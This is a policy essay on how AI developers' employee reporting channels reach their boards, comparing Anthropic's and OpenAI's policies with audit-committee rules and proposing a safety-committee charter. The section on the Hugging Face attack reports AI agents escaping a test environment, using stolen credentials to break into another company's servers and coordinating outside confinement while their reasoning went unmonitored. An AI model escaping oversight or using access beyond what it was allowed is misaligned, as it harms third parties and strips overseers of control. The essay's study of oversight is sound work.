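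Three later federal proposals (the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act) take a different approach and would not override stronger state laws, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) pointed out in December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. California's channel could therefore continue alongside any of them. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions safety frameworks and incident reports but no channel for employees.

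## The reporting channels AI developers have now

California requires the largest AI developers to run an anonymous channel but leaves most of its design to them, so what happens to an engineer's report depends mainly on her company's policy. OpenAI was the first leading developer to publish its policy, in October 2024, and Anthropic followed in December 2025. Both have since revised their policies. At both companies, a safety report normally goes to managers first. Anthropic's directors should learn of it within about three months, while OpenAI's learn of it if the compliance team decides they should.

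The commitments in the table come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, and OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January. OpenAI has separate procedures for misconduct and for safety concerns.

| | Anthropic: breaches of its safety framework | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: safety concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives a report | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or an executive who does not report to that officer | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, Security or the anonymous Integrity Line | Colleagues and managers in normal discussion; Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time |
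| Who looks into it | The officer's duties include addressing reports | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team | Compliance, with subject experts; not a formal investigation |
| When directors hear | Every quarter; promptly if the company confirms a breach with a material safety risk | The Audit Committee may hear, depending on how serious the allegation is | The Safety and Security Committee may hear, "as appropriate" |
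| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadlines | "Promptly", with no number of days | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, update within 30 days | None |
| If the recipient is accused | A director is among the recipients when the report concerns the officer | A check for conflicts of interest before anyone investigates | No rule |
| Appeal | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

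### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework. The officer receives and handles reports that the company has broken the framework, approves the development and release of models, and interprets the framework where its wording is unclear. Together with the chief executive, the officer gives final approval to the company's risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models and weigh them against the benefits.

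Suppose again that an engineer believes her colleagues cut short a biological weapons test, and that a risk report relied on the result. If she tells the officer, the person who must decide whether she is right has already approved the report. Regis Corporation's procedure had a similar weakness because it copied accounting complaints to the chief financial officer. The engineer can tell another executive instead, but that executive will normally work for the chief executive, who also approved the report.

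Anthropic has changed its rule for reports about the officer. Under the policy it published in December 2025, those reports went to the company's president, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports employees of AI developers. The July 2026 framework promises that at least one recipient will be a member of the board. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is also a director, so the company could keep this promise by sending the report to her alone. A promise to include an independent director would rule that out.

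Anthropic revised its separate reporting policy in February 2026 and posted the new version in March. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) listed additional reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible violation. An engineer who isn't sure whether a shortened test violates the framework can therefore ask before accusing anyone. But if Anthropic doesn't count such questions as reports, the board may never hear about them.

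### When Anthropic's board hears

The quarterly updates must cover reports of possible breaches whether or not the company confirmed them. This is an advantage over many accounting hotlines, where a compliance officer can dismiss a complaint without the directors knowing it existed. A director who learns that reports were dismissed can at least ask to see the files. However, the update goes to the whole board, including the chief executive and the president, and the framework does not promise that it will contain more than a summary of the reports. SB 53 does require a large developer to share the reports themselves.

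Directors hear sooner only if the company has confirmed the breach and judged the safety risk to be material. Managers will usually make both judgements, and the investigation that comes first has no deadline. A model could reach the public during that investigation.

The second judgement can be hard. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It concluded that every shortfall posed minimal risk. The delay clearly made little difference, but only an expert could judge whether a stronger test would have revealed a dangerous ability. If an employee reported a weak test today and the company reached the same conclusion, the board would not hear of it until the next quarterly update.

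Anthropic also promises to show final, unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees and to send the board each report with the internal feedback on it. The same material goes to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as a body of five financially disinterested members. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to ask for an outside review of a risk report. An employee who openly disagrees with a risk report may therefore reach the directors faster than one who uses the anonymous channel.

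Sharing the reports widely also strengthens anonymity. If 200 people have read a risk report, a complaint about its reasoning could have come from any of them. This doesn't help the engineer in the example, because the report may not mention that the test ended early, in which case only the people who ran it would know.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the framework's main procedures. The reviewer could compare the log of employees' reports with the updates the board received, much as an external auditor could compare a company's complaint log with the audit committee's minutes. But the framework does not require this check, and the review does not cover whether the company's safety decisions were right.

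### Concerns that break no rule

Anthropic's anonymous safety channel is for reporting breaches of its framework, which now contains fewer firm commitments. Before February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the risks of its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. It also publishes safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". If the company misses one of those goals, or releases a model without a safeguard that appears only among the recommendations, an employee who notices may have no breach to report.

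The framework is also easier to change than an accounting rule. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Some changes were minor clarifications, and others strengthened oversight by giving the trust more power. Still, the two executives could respond to an inconvenient complaint by proposing a change to the framework, whereas a chief financial officer cannot ask the company's board to change an accounting standard.

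The most serious concerns may not involve a breach. In November 2026 the news site Axios reported that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic feared new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), the researchers also accused management of putting the race ahead of safety. Anthropic could run every test, write its risk report, obtain both approvals and release a model that one of its researchers thinks is dangerous. She could object in feedback on the risk report or use the company's general forum for safety concerns, which Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists separately from the anonymous channel. Separate internal policies cover breaches of law and other misconduct, but AIWI noted in December 2025 that Anthropic had not published them.

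### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI's policy covers far more. Anyone who works for the company, including contractors, may report a good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The concern need not involve a broken rule or a minimum number of deaths. Employees can report anonymously and exchange messages with the compliance team through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI says it has no access to data that would identify them.

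OpenAI's next step depends on how it classifies the report. If the report is a credible allegation of misconduct, an investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or a company policy. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30. In some cases, including those about retaliation, it may check with the person who reported 30 to 45 days after closing the file to see whether they need support or have suffered for reporting.

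OpenAI handles a safety concern through a review, which it says is not a formal investigation. Compliance staff and subject experts check whether "the right decision makers" are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. If so, the review can end there. If not, Compliance may take the matter to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance tells the person who raised the concern when the review is over, but OpenAI sets no deadline for finishing it.

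Developers have good reasons to treat the two kinds of report differently. Their researchers disagree about safety every day, and most of these disagreements involve no wrongdoing. If each one led to interviews and a document search, people might stop arguing openly. Compliance staff can also find out who made a decision and what that person knew, but they are poorly placed to judge whether a safeguard is strong enough.

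Enron shows the weakness of checking whether the right people approved a decision. A reviewer who asked only that about the Raptors might have closed Sherron Watkins's complaint in a day, even though she was objecting that those people were wrong. OpenAI's reviewers also ask whether the decision-makers had enough information, which would reveal that a warning never reached them. But they can still close a case in which executives understood the warning and put the release date first.

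### Whether a skipped test is misconduct

OpenAI lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as an example of a safety concern and intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. A skipped test could therefore be either, depending on the reason, which the engineer who reports it may not know. If she writes that the team ran out of time, she has raised a safety concern, which has no deadline for a response. If she writes that her manager deliberately dropped the test to meet a release date, she has alleged misconduct and should get an update within 30 days.

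She has a way around this problem, because OpenAI also counts breaches of laws on safe AI development as misconduct, even unintentional ones. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large frontier developer to break its published framework, so she could cite that law and ask for the misconduct procedure. OpenAI might disagree, but it would have to explain why a breach of the framework was not also a breach of the law.

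The policy defines retaliation broadly, including isolating someone or reducing her responsibilities. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management", an exception a manager could easily invoke after a few difficult months with an employee who kept objecting. As *Murray* confirmed for Section 806, a manager can retaliate without ill will toward the employee.

### OpenAI's safety committee

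OpenAI has a board committee that could receive these concerns directly. The Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company that develops the models. The committee oversees safety and security at both. The foundation has also appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He joins the company's own board only as a non-voting observer. Members like these should be able to follow a technical complaint that an ordinary director could not.

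But employees have no stated right to take a complaint there. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, OpenAI answered that people could submit reports to a board member or board committee, but the January 2026 policy does not list directors among the people to approach. An employee can presumably still write to Kolter, but without a published route she can't know whether he would read the message himself or forward it to Compliance.

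OpenAI also told the institute that its whistleblowing staff could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. The policy leaves some doubt about how independent they are, because investigators of misconduct report their findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. The policy has no separate procedure if that manager is the chief executive.

### AIWI's assessment

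AIWI had reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and discussed its findings with the company. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published. In a preliminary count, AIWI judged that 8 of its 13 recommendations had been significantly or partially addressed, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI had told AIWI that it was already revising the policy, so AIWI's advice may not have caused the changes.

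The count is useful as a list of what changed, but it is a poor measure of the policy's quality because a recommendation that OpenAI addressed only partially counts as much as one it addressed significantly. AIWI presents the new deadlines, one of the three critical improvements, as applying to the policy in general, but in the policy they appear under misconduct. An employee who raises a safety concern is promised only a message at the end of the review.

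AIWI also found important gaps in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI does not explain how independent the compliance team is from executives and lawyers, and it offers no appeal and no direct way to reach the safety committee. The policy also doesn't commit OpenAI to several of SB 53's requirements, including monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to directors, though AIWI recognised that OpenAI may do these things without mentioning them. Anthropic's framework also omits the monthly updates, but the company says it covers such legal requirements in separate documents.

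OpenAI may go further than SB 53 by letting everyone use the Integrity Line, not only covered employees. AIWI praised this and suggested that the company might regard all its employees as covered by the law. That reading may be too generous, since a company can open its hotline to everyone and still argue in court that a particular engineer had no protection under SB 53.

### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

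Much less is known about the other large developers. AIWI reported in December 2025 that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the French developer Mistral had published no whistleblowing policy, or only fragments of one. The Future of Life Institute's survey gives some information about two of these companies' policies, but it relies on the companies' own descriptions.

xAI answered that it had a policy but did not make it public. Of the five kinds of concern that the institute listed, xAI said that its policy explicitly covered only one, violations of laws and regulations. The other four were breaches of the company's safety framework, credible safety concerns that break no rule, pressure to suppress such concerns, and misleading statements to outsiders. xAI accepted anonymous reports, but it did not specify any technical means of protecting the sender and set no deadlines.

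Google DeepMind said that its policy covered all five. It also described the policy as public, pointing to Google's code of conduct and several internal policies. Only the code is public, which probably explains why AIWI reached the opposite conclusion. The survey's published answers run together where a company skipped a question, but the layout suggests that Google DeepMind also claimed the strongest deadlines: acknowledgement within 7 days, updates within 30 and a final outcome within 90. Anyone whose case missed a deadline could take it higher in the company or to a regulator. If that is accurate, it is a firmer promise than either Anthropic or OpenAI has published for safety concerns, though nobody outside the company can check the wording.

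Internal reporting channels matter more if employees can't speak publicly. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that staff at Google DeepMind in London have objected to legally binding limits on what they may say. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI told the institute that its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures but not reports inside the company or to regulators.

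The institute published no answers from Meta. As a listed company, Meta must have a Section 301 procedure, as must the parent companies of Google DeepMind and xAI. Outsiders therefore know more about an accountant's right to reach independent directors at these three developers than about a safety researcher's right to do so.

### A warning before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Months earlier, two employees had e-mailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The *New York Times* saw the messages, and its report appears in Business Standard's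 *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that the company added no security measures.

The headline is slightly misleading, because the executives did answer. They considered the warning and put the schedule first. A rule requiring a reply to every employee would have made no difference. The two employees needed to reach someone who was not responsible for the release date, as did the Boeing engineer who wrote to the manager of the 737 programme.

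It is unclear whether any director heard the warning, or whether the employees tried the Integrity Line. If the employees had used it, the policy would have allowed Compliance either to conclude that the right executives had made an informed decision about priorities, or to send the matter to the Safety and Security Committee, whose members would then have had months to ask how the company was monitoring its tests.

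The episode is strong evidence that a serious warning can stop at an AI developer's executives, but weaker evidence that a direct line to the board would have prevented the attack. Directors might have accepted the executives' answer, as Boeing's did after the first crash. Executives at a company like OpenAI probably receive many warnings, and reporters look for the ones that came before a disaster. Better monitoring might also have failed to stop the agents. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who leads AIWI, and two co-authors argue that OpenAI failed to monitor the agents' reasoning even after it had caught them breaking out of confinement to work together. If they are right, the two employees had identified a weakness that mattered.

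### The three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. On 8 October the three published a letter to the company's safety leadership, and OpenAI replied the next day. Both sides say the dismissals followed questions about how the researchers had handled information, but they dispute whether that was the real reason.

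| | What the researcher says | Role at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and gave no details | Technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack |
| Balesni | OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations; he denies sharing intellectual property | Helped to investigate the attack and worked on keeping AI models possible to monitor |
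| Wang | OpenAI cited her access to an executive's e-mail; she says she once needed that access for work and could not get it removed | Safety researcher who coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development |

Balesni, Wang and Korbak made these statements on X, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives the fullest account of them. Koch adds that Wang says she opened an executive's message by accident and reported it within minutes. According to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from material before he shared it.

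CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying of the three researchers it fired that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter. The researchers had asked OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models.

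The public evidence does not establish who is right. An employer can have good reasons not to publish details about former employees, and a company with valuable secrets has to enforce its rules for protecting them. But a general accusation is hard to rebut, and Korbak says he received nothing in writing. There is also reason for suspicion in the timing. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said on 12 September that OpenAI would give outside evaluators more access, and within weeks the company dismissed the person who dealt with one of them. That is consistent with retaliation, but also with an employee being more open with outsiders than the company had allowed.

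None of these accounts describes a dismissal for using the Integrity Line, so the episode does not test that channel. It does show a gap in the protection for employees who report elsewhere. OpenAI promises that employees may report to outside authorities, meaning government bodies such as regulators, law enforcement and legislatures, but METR is a non-profit. SB 53 does not list outside evaluators as protected recipients either, so Korbak's conversations with METR probably would not count as protected reports even if they were the true cause of his dismissal.

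An independent review could make OpenAI's account more credible without exposing its secrets. In its reported statements, OpenAI mentions a thorough investigation but not who carried it out or whether a director uninvolved in the decision examined the evidence. If managers investigated the researchers and decided to dismiss them, their remaining colleagues have only the managers' account to rely on. The three researchers said the dismissals had already discouraged other employees from speaking freely. OpenAI denies punishing people for speaking, but employees who are unsure which side to believe may keep quiet anyway.

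### How many employees stay silent

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. The figure is not reliable enough to use. Movchan Agency ran the survey, but its sample size and recruitment method are unknown, so the "AI workers" could be researchers at leading developers or almost anyone in the technology industry. Although the headline is about safety, the question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so the 82% would include someone who once kept quiet about a chatbot getting dates wrong.

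AIWI cites two better-known figures on the risk of reporting internally. About 75% of successful whistleblowers at the SEC had first reported inside their companies, while 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC had documented involved people who had done so. If both figures described the same population, internal reporters would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the SEC:

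(0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 6.3.

The two figures cover different populations, one of successful cases and one of retaliation cases, so the true ratio could be quite different. The direction of the difference is plausible, because a company can't easily punish someone whose report it doesn't know about. An anonymous internal channel should reduce the difference if employees trust it. The best evidence of trust would be the channel's own records, such as the number of reports, the share sent anonymously and the number of reporters who later complained of retaliation. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its reporting policy and has informally shared some information on use of the channel with METR. AIWI wrote in December 2025 that Anthropic would be the first AI company to publish regular figures if it did so.

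## Designing a reporting line to a board safety committee

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI developers, eleven of whom had worked at OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Six signed anonymously. The letter called for a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns about risk with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They accepted that employees should try such a process before going public, but only once it existed.

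The signatories also doubted that special governance structures could overcome the companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight. They wanted a line to the board, but not as their only option. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has since published a general right to take a safety concern to an independent director. A company that wanted to offer one could take much of the design from Section 301, though it would face problems that audit committees mostly avoid.

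| | Audit committee | Safety committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the procedure | Independent directors | The same |
| Advisers and money | The committee hires, the company pays | The same, plus access to models, test logs and computing power |
| Anonymous reports | Open to every employee | The same, plus contractors and outside testers |
| Records | Complaints and what happened to them | The same, plus the model version and the test results |
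| Standard for judging a concern | Accounting rules that others wrote | The company's own framework, and expert opinion where it is silent |
| Who can judge the answer | Directors who understand accounts, helped by the external auditor | Directors with technical knowledge, helped by specialists |
| Time available | Usually weeks | Sometimes days |
| Independence from founders | Partly protected by the SEC's rule | Depends on the company's own arrangements |
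| Power over the outcome | The company needs audited accounts | Only what the company or a regulator has granted |

### What carries over

The audit committee's ownership of the complaint procedure is the most valuable part of the Sarbanes-Oxley model to copy. A safety committee that owns the procedure decides who runs the hotline, who reads the original reports and who investigates them. SB 53 leaves these choices to the company, which can give them to its directors without a new law.

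The committee's authority to hire advisers needs to include a right of access for them. A forensic accountant can do a great deal with documents and a spreadsheet, but someone checking a safety test may need the unreleased model, a version of it without safeguards, the logs of earlier tests and enough computing power to run new ones. Management controls all of these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading developers, calls for auditors to have the same access. Without such a right, a committee with a generous budget could hire an excellent biologist who then has to wait for management to grant access.

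The hotline companies that take accounting complaints could also take safety reports, but anonymity is harder to preserve when only four people ran the reported test. The committee can help by asking for the records of several tests at once, so that its request does not reveal which one somebody reported.

Record-keeping must also go further than it does for accounting complaints, because an invoice stays the same, while a developer may have changed the model, its filters and its instructions several times within a few months. Unless the company preserves the version that the employee was worried about, together with the test results, the investigator may end up examining a different product.

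### When no rule settles the question

An audit committee can compare a disputed sale with an accounting standard. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria exist yet for auditing advanced AI. A critic could conclude that directors would have to judge a safety concern by instinct alone.

Many concerns can be reduced to questions of fact, however. Did the company run the test it had promised? Did the summary that executives read match the results? Did the person who approved the release know about any discrepancy? A competent investigator can answer these questions without deciding how dangerous AI is. Questions like these would have covered much of what went wrong at Enron and Boeing.

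A researcher may agree that the company followed every rule and still think the model is dangerous. The committee could then ask two outside specialists whether the concern is serious enough to resolve before release. If the specialists disagree, the directors have to use their own judgement, as audit committees do with difficult accounting estimates. The committee should also judge each report by the safety framework in force when the events happened, so that management can't respond to an awkward report by changing the rule.

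### Directors who can follow the argument

Few directors can judge a technical safety concern. OpenAI has put specialists on its committee, but such specialists are scarce, and Brundage and colleagues note that many own shares in the companies that need oversight.

The SEC's independence rule would not exclude directors with large shareholdings, because it bans fees and control but allows share ownership. Owning shares does little harm when a committee is deciding whether to record a sale in December, but when it is deciding whether to delay a valuable product, a director whose fortune depends on the share price has much the same interest as the executives. A safety committee therefore needs a stricter rule on shareholdings, even though that will make qualified members harder to find.

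Engaging specialists in advance also helps, because agreeing a contract, checking for conflicts of interest and signing confidentiality agreements could easily take longer than the ten days before a release.

### Committees that founders can replace

A committee is not very independent if the people it may have to oppose can remove its members. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, while the founders' votes control the other three seats. As with the audit committee, Anthropic could limit the safety committee to members the founders cannot remove. But the founders helped choose the first trustees, and the law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was a gamble on the trustees' character.

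OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints and removes every director of the commercial company, but many people sit on both boards. The law professor Ellen Aprill said of these shared directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board.

Fixed terms and published reasons for any removal would make it harder, though not impossible, to get rid of an inconvenient director. Formal authority also has limits. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, had led to the dismissal, so the episode did not test how a board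 responds to a safety report. But the directors had the legal authority to dismiss him and still could not make the decision last. A board may find it easier to delay one product for a week than to replace its chief executive, which is a reason to give the committee explicit power to order such a delay.

### Power over a release

Audit committees have some leverage over the publication of accounts because a listed company must file audited accounts and the auditor answers to the committee. AI developers generally do not need anything comparable to an auditor's opinion before they release a model.

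Under an October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, OpenAI's committee has the formal power to require changes to safety procedures and to halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. Ordinarily, however, an internal group advises and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

Anthropic requires its board and the trust to approve a risk report in advance only when the decision depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to dangers other developers already create. Otherwise, they learn of the decision after executives have made it. For most releases, a director who heard a researcher's warning in time would have to persuade colleagues to intervene in a decision that the company's rules leave to executives.

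The committee should be able to delay a launch for a short, fixed period if it decides that a particular question needs an answer first. It would not have to decide that the model is dangerous. A delay of this kind is the best answer to executives who reasonably object that part-time directors should not make engineering decisions a few days before a launch. Directors asked to make those decisions might approve everything, or block a release for fear of blame.

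### Ten days before a release

Suppose a researcher discovers, ten days before a new model's release, that her team never tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons in languages other than English. She reports the gap through a channel, but the board sees the channel's reports only at its quarterly meetings.

If reports arrive evenly over a 90-day quarter, the average wait for the next meeting is 90 ÷ 2 = 45 days. The directors hear in time only if a meeting falls within the next ten days, which has a chance of 10 ÷ 90, or about 11%. In practice the chance will be lower, because somebody has to prepare the papers. If the deadline for papers is a week before the meeting, the report has to arrive between seven and ten days ahead of it, a window of three days in 90.

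| How directors hear | Average wait | Chance of hearing before the release |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly meeting | 45 days | 11% |
| Quarterly meeting, papers close 7 days earlier | 52 days | 3% |
| Monthly meeting | 15 days | 33% |
| Notice to the chair within 24 hours | Under 1 day | Almost certain, if the channel works |

All of these figures assume that nobody stops the report before it reaches directors. If three reviewers each forwarded only four in five valid concerns, the 11% would fall to about 6%. Monthly meetings would help, but they would still miss two releases in three. The minimum frequency in SB 53 and Anthropic's regular updates are both quarterly, which is reasonable for showing directors a pattern but too infrequent to reliably warn them about a launch.

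If the committee chair is notified within 24 hours, at least nine days remain before the planned release. That is enough time to find out whether the test really is missing, whether the people approving the release know, and whether the team can run it in time. A proper investigation would take longer. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) put even a rapid review, which gives only limited assurance, at six to eight weeks. A rapid review that started the day after the report would end 33 to 47 days after the planned release.

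An immediate-notice rule therefore lets directors choose whether to allow the release, delay it, or ask the company to release the model to a small group of customers while the team runs the missing test. If directors have no power to delay the release, the notice mostly ensures that they know about the problem when the model goes out.

### What false alarms cost

A wrong or trivial report does very little harm if its only effect is to reach the chair. If 20 reports a year concerned upcoming releases and each took three hours to read and discuss, the chair would spend 60 hours on them. That is a lot of work for a part-time director, but a company can pay for the time.

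Delays are a much greater burden. Gomez and colleagues cite about 110 days between major releases, or 3.3 releases a year. If one report delayed each release by seven days, the company would lose about 23 days a year. Organisations that run hotlines find a little under half of accounting reports at least partly correct. If the same were true of safety reports, false alarms would account for roughly 12 of those 23 days. Nobody has published a rate for safety reports, and the true one could be very different.

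The committee can compare the two sides of the decision with a simple rule. A delay is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the delay prevents serious harm, *L* is the size of that harm and *C* is the cost of waiting. If a week's delay costs $100 million and the harm would be $1 billion, *p* must be above 10%. One missing test will rarely justify a figure that high, because the test might have found nothing and nobody might have misused the model. If the harm could reach $50 billion, a chance of 0.2% is enough. These numbers are illustrative, and the rule leaves out deaths unless somebody puts a price on them. It does support reserving delays for the gravest dangers, and looking for ways to make them cheaper, such as a limited release.

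Rushing a launch can also lose a company money. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that Alphabet lost $100 billion of market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The mistakes were embarrassing rather than a safety failure, but a board should consider the cost of a bad launch when it weighs the cost of waiting.

False alarms can also do less visible damage, since a chair who has received three groundless reports may read the fourth less carefully. A researcher who opposes all new models could report every one of them. Notifying the chair without automatically delaying the release limits the harm in both cases, because the chair can read a weak report and let the release proceed.

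### Clauses for a charter

A committee's charter sets out its duties and powers. The following clauses would cover the points above.

1. Only independent directors serve on the committee. They receive no pay from the company except directors' fees, and none holds shares worth more than a stated limit. If the company removes a member, it publishes its reasons.
2. Employees, contractors and outside testers may report any concern about severe harm from the company's models, whether or not anyone has broken a rule.
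3. An outside firm receives the reports and sends the full text to the chair and to the compliance team at the same time. Nobody may try to identify an anonymous reporter.
4. The chair receives a report within 24 hours if it concerns a model due for release within 30 days, alleges a severe danger from a model already in use, or names an executive. Other reports go to the chair in a weekly list, with the full text attached.
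5. The person who reported receives an acknowledgement within two business days, an update at least every month and an explanation of the outcome.
6. The chair chooses the investigator, who may not be someone who approved the work in question or whose bonus depends on the release.
7. The committee hires its own advisers at the company's expense. The company gives them the models, records and computing power they ask for within one business day.
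8. The chair may delay a release for up to seven days, and a majority of the committee may extend the delay. Only the full board may end it early, and it must record its reasons.
9. The company preserves the relevant model version, test results and messages until the committee agrees to their deletion.
10. The committee judges a report by the safety framework in force at the time. Management must tell the committee if it proposes to change a provision that an open report concerns.
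11. Anyone facing dismissal or demotion after making a report may ask the committee to review the decision before it takes effect, and may do so through the outside firm.
12. The committee appoints an outside reviewer every year to test the procedure. Nothing in the charter limits anyone's right to go to the authorities.

The fourth clause depends mainly on facts that a hotline operator can check, such as the release date and the names in the report. If the clause said "serious concerns", the decision would return to whoever judges seriousness. An operator will still sometimes misjudge what counts as a severe danger, but the weekly list limits that mistake to a few days.

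Management would probably resist the eighth clause most, because giving one person the power to delay a product looks excessive. But waiting for the committee to assemble could use up several of the ten days available. The seven-day limit and the board's right to intervene keep the power small. A company that still found it unacceptable could require two members to agree.

Under the eleventh clause, a person who reported anonymously must tell the outside firm who she is to get her dismissal reviewed, and the committee will then know too. The committee could instead review every dismissal in the safety teams, which would keep her anonymous but involve directors in many ordinary personnel decisions.

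### Who could play the auditor's part

At a listed company, the external auditor asks managers and directors separately about accounting complaints. Nobody is assigned to do the same for safety complaints. The auditor could ask about those too, but evaluating the answers is not part of its role.

Schuett argues that AI developers need an internal audit department with its own line to the board, like Cynthia Cooper's at WorldCom, and suggests that it could also receive employees' concerns. Employees might trust it more than other departments, and they could discuss company secrets with it because it is part of the company. None of the leading developers appeared to have such a department when he wrote.

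Schuett acknowledges that auditors slow things down, that senior managers find informal ways to influence them, and that few people know both auditing and AI. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which a chief audit executive inside the company sets the programme and brings in outside specialists as needed. The most sensitive material can then stay with internal staff. This would suit a safety committee well because it would give part-time directors some full-time help. But a department that receives and investigates reports can't credibly certify that it handles them properly, so an outsider would still have to do that.

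Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for outside auditors. It has four levels of assurance, and the auditors would see more of a reporting channel at each successive level. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched an institute called AVERI in January 2026 to promote such audits (Fortune, 2026).

| Level | Length | Rough cost | What the auditor could learn about the channel |
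|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | What the documents and key staff say about reporting lines |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | What happened to past warnings, from escalation logs, decision records and interviews |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | How the company handles warnings as they arise, from continuous access to safety discussions |
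| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Whether the company is hiding something, using unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers |

The costs are rough estimates for audits of a company's overall safety and security, and a review of the reporting channel alone should cost much less. In January 2026 the first level was feasible, and Brundage and colleagues thought the second would be feasible by the middle of the year if companies invested in it. The third and fourth were still research projects. A reporting channel needs something like the second level, because at the first the auditor mostly has to rely on what the company says.

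Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* discusses critics' objection that AI models are changing faster than the methods for testing them. This is a serious problem for anyone certifying that a model is safe, but a much smaller one for an auditor checking whether a researcher's report reached a director, which the auditor can establish from two logs and a few interviews. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive kind, with findings that stay valid longest.

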